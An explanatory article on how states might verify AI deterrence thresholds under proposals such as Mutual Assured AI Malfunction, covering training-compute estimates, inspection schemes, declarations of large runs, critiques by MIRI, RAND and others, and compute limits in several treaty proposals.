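# Transparency and inspection measures for verifying AI deterrence thresholds

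## What an AI deterrence threshold is and why rivals would need to observe it

An AI deterrence threshold is a level of AI activity or capability at which a state has said it will respond to a rival with sabotage or force, or at which the rival expects it to. The idea is part of a wider debate about how governments might restrain one another in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a looser arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Both proposals assume that a government can tell when another country's project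 has gone too far. Governments could use transparency and inspection measures to find this out, such as declarations of large training runs or visits to data centers.

Observing a rival's progress is more urgent in AI deterrence than in nuclear deterrence because the response comes earlier. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear "red line", the usual term in this literature for a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe MAIM as preemption, in which a state disrupts a rival's project once it perceives an imminent threat. The state must therefore decide whether to strike by estimating how far the rival's research has progressed.

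After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but some senior US officials still doubted that the American monopoly had ended. In an essay that recounts the episode, the Modern War Institute at West Point uses the term "threshold observability" for the problem of telling whether a rival has crossed a threshold. It expects no comparable physical evidence when the first superintelligent system appears.

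### What a threshold needs in order to deter

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by threatening a harmful response. In the framework of *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the deterring state makes known what will trigger a response, and the rival has to believe that the state can carry it out and is willing to bear the consequences. When the threat is sabotage, the harm falls on the project itself. Hackers might corrupt a training run or damage its hardware, and in the extreme case missiles might hit the data center. A rival that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment harms the rival in some other way, such as through economic sanctions, so that it ends up worse off even if the project succeeds.

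MIRI lists three conditions that concern the threshold itself:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the threshold.
2. The deterring state can monitor the threshold.
3. The deterring state can communicate the threshold clearly.

MIRI illustrates its framework with US efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a case that comes close to meeting all three. The threshold is the start of a large-scale attack, so no invasion can bypass it. An invasion fleet is hard to hide, and both governments understand what would count as invading, even though the US is ambiguous about how it would respond.

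AI thresholds fit the conditions less well. Suppose a state forbids its rival's training runs above a certain size, but the rival builds the dangerous system with a smaller run. The deterrent has failed even though the rival respected the threshold, and better monitoring would not have helped.

Analysts disagree about how clearly a state must communicate its threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it need not be precise. US generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold set at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed test) would be too vague to shape expectations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that deterrence works only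 if the key decision-makers already believe in the regime, and some of them may be unaware of it. Ambiguity also makes monitoring harder, because inspectors can check a number or a listed activity but have nothing to check if the two sides have never agreed on the threshold.

### Capabilities and their observable stand-ins

Some thresholds describe what AI systems can do. The leading example is intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research on their own to build their successors. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Such thresholds are close to the danger strategists have in mind, which helps them meet the first condition.

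It does much worse on the second. MIRI observes that AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so a rival can advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. A developer that sets out to build a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher. Capabilities can also rise after training, when developers refine a model or connect it to software that lets it act as an agent. Specialists with direct access to models have trouble keeping up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the evaluation group METR.

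A developer can examine its own operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing capacity. The first figure comes close to a direct measure of recursion, but it depends on access to internal systems, which a foreign government would have to obtain by consent or by spying.

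The alternative is to set the threshold on something easier to see from outside, such as the computation used in training, the number of chips in a building or the electricity they draw. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favor accounting for computation. They reason that electricity has many other uses, and that algorithms and data take up so little physical space that accounting for them would require far more intrusive searches.

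However, these quantities are only proxies for the risk. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Choosing a threshold is therefore a compromise between how closely it tracks the risk and how easily a rival can check it.

### False alarms and missed detections

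A state that observes a rival poorly may conclude that the rival has crossed the threshold when it has not (a false alarm), or fail to notice when it has (a missed detection). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In the second, US intelligence fails to notice that China is using a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

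In both examples, the stand-in was a poor measure of the capability. The chips were there for another purpose, and the important new architecture required no conspicuous purchase. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. A state that treats any large chip order as a crossing will miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones.

Fear of a missed detection can also make a government more willing to act on doubtful evidence. AI Frontiers describes a state that suspects its rival is near a breakthrough and must choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. If the state believes that waiting could let its rival dominate it permanently, it may see attacking as the less harmful mistake.

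### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is the most common stand-in, and two formulas give an estimate of it. One starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3×10²⁵ operations. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones are counted.

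The other formula starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × peak rate × utilization × time**

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that rate it achieves in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for AI hardware, has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4×10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 3×10²⁵ operations, enough to train the model above. They would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster ten times as large would need about 29 days at the same utilization.

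Because the formulas draw on different evidence, an inspector can check one against the other. If a company declares only the 500-billion-parameter model, but its 10,000 chips were busy for 290 days, about 200 days of work are unexplained. The comparison is approximate. At 50% utilization, the same 90 days yield almost 4×10²⁵ operations, and the first formula, applied to the initial training text alone, leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. An observer who sees only the outside of the building must estimate the chip count and utilization, then guess what the chips were doing.

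A correct count of training compute can still be a poor guide to capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. Even then, a threshold at 10²⁶ would have missed some frontier models.

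McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026. Lowering a deterrence threshold to that level would make monitoring harder, because inspectors would have to track clusters a tenth the size. By the hardware formula, 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 290 days.

Developers have also discussed a measure closer to what a model has learned. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A rival government could use this measure only if it had access to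 the model or trusted the company's figures.

Any numerical threshold the parties choose will become outdated as better algorithms and chips let later projects do more with the same budget. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* expects any deterrence regime to be temporary. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that states could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed amount of compute. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while governments prepare defenses.

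### Four questions for any verification scheme

Verification means checking, by agreed methods, that another party is doing what it declared or promised. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, begin with declarations, in which organizations confidentially report the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. The inspecting state then has to check the inspected state's claims by answering four questions about that state.

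1. **Are the declared uses accurate?** The inspected state may say that it trained one model when it trained another, or misreport the data.
2. **Do the declared uses have the required properties?** An honest declaration can still describe a violation. A developer might openly report a model and hope that nobody notices it lacks a required approval.
3. **Are there undeclared uses at declared sites?** A data center on the list could run a secret project alongside its reported work.
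4. **Are there hidden sites?** The inspected state may have kept a whole data center off the list, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

A verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a state that means to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false declarations but only one in ten hidden sites, a careful violator would build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues add that a state could also combine small violations, doing part of the forbidden work at a declared site and the rest elsewhere. They therefore suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit, for example at half of it.

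Their scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is about the scale of the 10,000-chip example. Below that scale, checks would have to cover smaller clusters and eventually consumer hardware, and small violations would become hard to tell from measurement error. The four answers also don't establish that the rule was a good one. Inspectors could confirm that every training run stayed under 10²⁶ operations without knowing whether a smaller run had produced the capability the threshold was meant to catch.

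### Verification and national technical means

A state can also watch its rival without permission or help, using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are known as national technical means. Baker and colleagues group signals intelligence with human sources and cyber intrusion in a broader category, national intelligence activities, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. A major advantage of intelligence is that a state may be able to start gathering it alone, before any agreement exists. Its drawbacks, they write, are that it is adversarial, may not be effective, and produces findings that third parties have difficulty checking.

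Under verification, a government that has built a large data center for ordinary cloud services can show records and admit inspectors to clear up a false alarm. By contrast, a government under satellite surveillance may not know that it is under suspicion, and it has reasons to mislead the observer. According to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage will probably spread false information that understates its progress. An intrusion that reveals a rival's progress can also yield the secrets needed to catch up, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

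Verification could also leak sensitive information. Baker and colleagues would limit this risk with equipment that examines sensitive material inside a secure system and releases little more than a pass or fail result. The larger obstacle is that the inspected state can refuse. They note that nuclear non-proliferation practice allows inspectors to presume a violation when a state refuses. A refusal is therefore some evidence of a violation, but a government might also refuse because it wants to protect its companies' models.

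Satellites and other remote sensors are most useful for the fourth question, because a large data center is easy to spot and has a heavy power supply. They help much less with the first three. Baker and colleagues warn of "a large leap" between locating a data center and determining how its owner uses it. The same chips can serve millions of chatbot customers or run automated AI research.

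## The inspection clause in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025 as part of a strategy that also included keeping weaponizable AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a state's economy and armed forces. Sabotage under MAIM would begin with covert interference and move on to open attacks if that failed. Inspection has a supporting role. They argue, in a sentence quoted by MIRI, that the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", such as inspection. A state with inspectors would not have to rely on spying alone when deciding whether to attack.

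Inspections could make the inspecting state less likely to attack by mistake and let the inspected state keep its ordinary services running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang particularly want to spare data centers that only serve consumers, such as those that run a chatbot. They liken mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Their other measures include location verification, which confirms where a chip is, and AI systems that could act as inspectors.

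Espionage remains part of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They also advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other states can see into its projects and disrupt them without missiles. However, a project open to a rival's spies is also easier to steal from.

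### The circularity objection

MIRI published its objection in April 2025. It agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states will not sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence. Its complaint is that the threat and the inspections each have to come before the other. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state wants to sabotage its rival's dangerous AI projects and leave the harmless ones alone.
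2. It cannot reliably tell them apart from outside, so it needs inspections.
3. The rival does not want to admit inspectors and will do so only if it fears sabotage.
4. The rival will fear sabotage only if it believes the state can tell when a project crosses the threshold.
5. The state cannot tell this without the inspections it is trying to obtain.

The strength of this argument depends on the second step. If satellites and spies could reliably identify an intelligence recursion, the threat would be credible without inspections, which would then add little. If they could identify nothing, the threat would not be credible in the first place. The inspection clause works best between these extremes, where intelligence is good enough to support a threat but poor enough that both governments want better information.

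Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how MAIM would develop assumes a situation of this kind, though they do not answer the charge of circularity directly. In it, deterrence starts with what each state can do alone and later grows into international verification. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. A state could therefore form a suspicion about a particular site on its own, but that suspicion may not be enough to support a threat.

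### Treating refusal as the trigger

One possible solution is for a state to threaten sabotage against any large data center whose owner refuses to admit inspectors, instead of against any project that crosses the threshold. A refusal is easy to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this idea when they discuss a rival that hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency despite milder forms of pressure. They argue that other states would then have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

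A simple calculation shows when such a threat could work. Let *V* be the value of the project to its government, *s* the probability that the rival sabotages the project after a refusal, and *k* the cost of the secrets that inspectors would learn. A government with a harmless project loses *k* if it admits inspectors. If it refuses, it loses *s* × *V* on average. It should therefore admit them when:

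***k* < *s* × *V***

A government can have reason to accept some inspection even when the threat of sabotage is doubtful. If its project is worth $50 billion and the chance of sabotage is 10%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so it should accept inspection as long as the secrets exposed are worth less than that.

The calculation is different for a government whose project has crossed the threshold. If inspectors are sure to find the violation and the government then has to stop, it loses both *V* and *k*. If it refuses inspection, it loses at most *V*, so it does better to refuse even when it expects an attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes a similar point about MAIM as a whole. A state loses about as much by halting a program as by having it sabotaged, because either way it loses the program.

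A refusal is therefore ambiguous whenever *k* is large, as it may be for an ordinary commercial model. The inspecting state must then either attack a project that it cannot show to be dangerous or drop its threat. Changing the trigger solves the monitoring problem but not the problem of will, which is another of MIRI's conditions for deterrence. It also fits poorly with the clause's purpose, since inspections were supposed to protect harmless data centers and this threat makes some of them targets.

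MIRI considers a broader version, in which a state threatens ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. The state would not need to know which project was dangerous, because it could harm its rival elsewhere. MIRI thinks such coercion may be unprecedented and expects governments to resist it as blackmail, but acknowledges that a state might have no better option short of war. This version would also replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate.

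Coerced inspections would also be hard to trust. MIRI warns that any transparency a state gained this way would need the utmost scrutiny. A government that opens its data centers only to avoid punishment has a strong reason to show inspectors a clean declared site and move the forbidden work to a hidden one.

### Exchanging access instead of demanding it

Governments might also open their data centers to each other in order to see the other's. Neither would then need to threaten sabotage over a threshold it could not observe. MIRI recommends research into such arrangements, which would combine threats with inducements and assurances that both countries will share the benefits of AI. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI development in return for an American slowdown. Once both governments were willing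 to make that trade, each would have an interest in developing good verification methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would hurry to set up verification without strong pressure. They also argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt if they had no way to detect and stop violations. Wildeford and Delaney argue that low trust between the US and China makes it hard for either to communicate its intentions credibly, whether it is making a threat or offering a bargain.

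An exchange avoids this circularity, but somebody still has to make the first offer, and the two governments may value the exchange differently. The leader in AI has more secrets to lose by opening its data centers and may have less to learn in return. Some of the necessary methods also do not exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the US could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to trample them. It lists several unsolved technical problems in verifying claims about AI systems between countries, and adds that verification would need expertise in both computing and institutional design.

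MIRI prefers to move the threshold to an earlier stage of AI development, where a state can observe it without inspectors. For example, a deterrence regime could restrict the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A major drawback is that the regime would stop advanced AI development altogether, delaying its benefits as well as its dangers.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see a use for earlier thresholds, but they would start by deterring recursion and build up transparency around that threshold. If recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce thresholds with a wider safety margin. MIRI's sequence looks sounder on the narrow issue of circularity, because a state can use satellites to begin enforcing a limit on large concentrations of chips. But it would require governments to give up far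 more before they have seen any evidence that a dangerous project exists.

### Gradual progress and the time left to respond

Inspectors with full access would still have to decide when a permitted activity had become a forbidden one. MIRI uses the term "salami slicing" for a rival's advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose inspectors find on three successive visits that AI systems do 70%, 74% and then 79% of a laboratory's research. Their reports would all be accurate, but none would show when the laboratory had crossed the threshold.

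Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can clarify their thresholds as they go. Governments would keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, and if talks failed, a government could use early, limited sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far. Delaney compares the situation to Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. No published rule fixes what a jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would do so. The analogy is limited because both sides can track an aircraft and know roughly where the border is, whereas a government accused of automating too much research may sincerely believe that its rival has misjudged the facts.

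MIRI is also concerned that the gap between permitted work and a weapon, known in nuclear non-proliferation as the "breakout" distance, is short. AI that writes software on its own is an acceptable product, but it might also produce a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. MIRI argues that a threshold at the start of a recursion is the latest point at which a state could react, and it doubts that any government could monitor a rival closely enough or respond fast enough.

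The dispute is largely about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MIRI's David Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If inspectors came every 90 days, a three-week recursion could begin and end between visits, while a nine-month recursion would span about three visits.

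Delaney finds deterrence most plausible when AI progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A rival may not notice very fast progress until too late, while very slow progress may never give the leader a decisive advantage, so nobody has a reason to attack. Progress over months to years would probably leave a rival time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch a rival off guard, though Delaney would find that surprising given the fairly steady trend in AI progress.

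### Four observability problems

In AI Frontiers in August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold made a more detailed case against MAIM's reliance on mutual observation. Arnold accepts that deterrence between AI powers is worth pursuing and focuses on what they could see of each other.

The first problem is that MAIM relies on weak proxies for AI progress. States would mainly watch computation, chips and data centers, but Arnold argues that advances in algorithms, model architectures and efficient learning from data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than US frontier models required, and credited better algorithms among other reasons. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers said they had been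 surprised, which suggests that US intelligence agencies had given little warning.

R1 is a strong example of surprise but a weaker example of a missed threshold, because it was far from superintelligence and DeepSeek published the model's weights (its trained parameters), so foreign governments could study it as soon as it came out. They could not do this with a secret military project. Still, inspectors who had only counted DeepSeek's chips would probably have underestimated what the company could do with them.

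Nuclear inspectors have had better evidence than AI inspectors would have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a different warhead configuration. In such cases, treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent test for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers have examined models' internal components to work out what the models are doing, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

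Arnold's second problem is that a fast breakthrough could leave rivals no time to obtain a clear picture. Even the possibility of one could set off what Arnold calls a preemptive spiral. Each government reasons that if it appears close to superintelligence, its rival will attack, so it considers attacking first. It also knows that its rival is reasoning the same way. Inspections could slow the spiral by showing that neither side is close, provided that both governments trust the results and get them quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja again answer with their estimate of months to years.

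AI development is harder to monitor when it is dispersed. Arnold counted at least a dozen US companies working on frontier models in 2025, each with some degree of decentralization, and several more in allied European countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI-assisted verification could help "in the far future", when AI development needs less centralization or less computation. Arnold objected that these tools did not exist and might not exist until after AI had passed critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that research since the original proposal had provided an "early yet promising picture" of how states could carry out such measures.

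The burden also falls unevenly. It may be easier for China to spy on American companies, whose security Arnold calls shockingly lax, than for the US to spy on Chinese ones. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which faces fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence. But many of these companies publish their models openly, so American analysts can examine them. If Arnold is right about the overall balance, Washington would learn more from inspections than Beijing would, and China would have less reason to accept an even exchange.

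The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause a crisis. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy because observation helped keep nuclear deterrence stable. Even so, several botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. Arnold doubts that rivals racing for superintelligence would be as tolerant, given the risk of theft. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on rival AI development, since spying is their job even when the stakes are low. They are surely right that espionage will happen with or without MAIM, but that doesn't settle how a government would react to discovering it during a crisis, when the same intrusion might be preparation for sabotage. Inspections by consent have a clear advantage here because the inspected state knows who is visiting and why.

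Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the observability critique in general terms. They agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the development of advanced AI itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a reasonable defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but in making it they concede much of Arnold's description. If states cannot observe one another well, they need better ways to do so whatever strategy they adopt. Arnold's own recommendations, a wider set of indicators and clear thresholds for action, would make MAIM easier to operate.

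### RAND's critique

Rehman and colleagues published their commentary on March 13, 2025, before either of the other critiques. Their main concern was that fear of a hidden breakthrough would make the standoff unstable. Mazarr restates the argument in a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. Each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

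Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the US nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before its rival attacked, and then use its new capabilities to prevent the attack. If governments thought this could work, the threat would encourage them to hurry and to conceal their progress, which would undermine an inspection program.

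Analysts disagree about how large an attack would need to be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI hardware is concentrated in large data centers and that the best chips depend on fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. MIRI offers tentative evidence for RAND's side. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both countries' projects continued more slowly. MIRI stresses that the sample is small, and players in an exercise do not face the real consequences of escalation.

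Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to RAND's claim that a developer loses as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. MAIM would tie the threat of attack to especially risky methods such as recursion, so a developer could give up those methods, keep the rest of its program, and lose much less than it would in an attack. This helps only if the developer can convince its rival that it has given up recursion. Without inspection, a developer that complied could be attacked just like one that did not, so inspection is more important to MAIM than its supporting role in the original proposal suggests.

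RAND's commentary also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one. Both descriptions could fit if a government sabotages a harmless project after a false alarm, since it will believe it acted in self-defense while its victim will see an unprovoked attack.

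### Alternatives built on resilience

Several critics have since looked for strategies that depend less on catching a rival at the right moment. Mazarr proposes that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the US be open about its own posture. Mazarr also calls for better intelligence on Chinese AI, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a broad effort to protect society against AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favor making the American AI industry more resilient. They want the US to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI progress takes, without trying to restrict its pace.

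Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country complete dominance. MIRI also sees progress as gradual but concludes, more pessimistically, that small steps could add up to a decisive lead. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might act on fear of a sudden shift even if the fear is mistaken.

Delaney roughly estimates the prospects for MAIM, with the US as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and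 the calculation treats them as largely independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to fight back. Delaney says that whether the resulting standoff could last for years "depends crucially on verification", since a government that cannot confirm its rival's compliance has a reason to break out first.

Resilience could make that confirmation harder to obtain. Mazarr's measures to protect American AI include hiding and dispersing parts of its infrastructure, while the US learns as much as it can about China's. Under MAIM, states are meant to keep their projects visible and vulnerable. A government that hid and dispersed its data centers would make them safer from attack, but it would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors a list of the sites.

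## Declaring training runs above a compute threshold

Governments have asked companies to report large training runs before, but only to domestic regulators. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required American companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the same threshold to define a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by 机器之心.

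The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later.

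Such rules do little for a rival government. A company reports to a regulator that can question and fine it, and the regulator has no reason to share the report with a foreign government. A declaration meant to prevent a mistaken attack has to convince a rival that lacks those powers and has good reason to be suspicious.

### A bargain over warning

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a deliberately demanding case, an agreement between the US and China with four parts:

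1. Each country declares in advance any training run that will use more than an agreed amount of computation on covered chips. The agreement prohibits larger runs unless the country declares them and allows monitoring.
2. National law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
3. A technical secretariat, which the two countries govern jointly, receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looks wrong, it can request managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets.
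4. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

A record is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. One common method stores in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so an entry that is altered later no longer matches its fingerprint. This reveals changes to the record, but the secretariat needs the chip inventories to check whether the original entry was true.

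The main advantage of this design is that failing to declare a run is itself a violation. An inspecting state that discovers a large undeclared run does not have to show that the model is dangerous, which it might be unable to do. A declaration can also clear up a false alarm about a busy data center by providing an innocent explanation that the secretariat can check.

Developers have to declare training runs in advance because a large cluster leaves little time to react. By the hardware formula, a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Daley points out that if a regime detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. The design therefore also needs evidence from the chips during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

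Daley considers reciprocal warning a weaker agreement than a cap on capability, but easier to accept. A cap requires both countries to give up models they want to build, while reciprocal warning lets them keep building and lose only the chance to surprise each other.

A rough calculation shows why this suits evenly matched rivals. Let *V* be what a government gains by reaching an important advance unannounced, and suppose that its rival loses the same amount. Let *m* be the extra cost of the emergency program that a surprised government would have to mount, and *p* the chance that the government making the calculation gets there first. If warning would remove both the gain and the emergency, the government should accept it when:

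***p* × *V* < (1 − *p*) × (*V* + *m*)**

With even odds, the condition holds whenever surprise imposes any extra cost. A government with an 80% chance of making the advance first should accept only if *m* is more than three times *V*. If it also expects the advance to bring a lasting monopoly, *V* becomes so large that almost no emergency cost would justify giving up the surprise. This is why Daley thinks that a government expecting to fall behind would welcome warning, but a leader expecting a decisive advantage may refuse because it has nothing to gain.

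The US's view of the bargain would depend on how much its lead matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That lead would matter a great deal if superintelligence followed automated research within weeks, but little if it took years.

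Declarations are also risky under MAIM, because an honest one gives a rival the date and scale of a run it may want to sabotage. A government will therefore be reluctant to declare a run unless it is confident that rivals won't treat a declared run as grounds for attack in itself. Governments would probably need separate thresholds for declaration and sabotage. For example, they could require declarations from 10²⁵ operations and threaten sabotage only for undeclared runs or an intelligence recursion.

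### Thresholds in four proposals

Other proposals would ban the largest training runs outright, but their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training by restricting access to chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the numbers from all four. The last column of the table uses the hardware formula, assuming 40% utilization.

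| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight from | H100s that would reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² (approval and monitoring) | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | no lower tier | about 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (license) | about 320,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (registration and license) | about 320,000 |

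Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a threshold that is too high could be disastrous. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms will get more capability from each operation. Their ban would already have covered DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train. As precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

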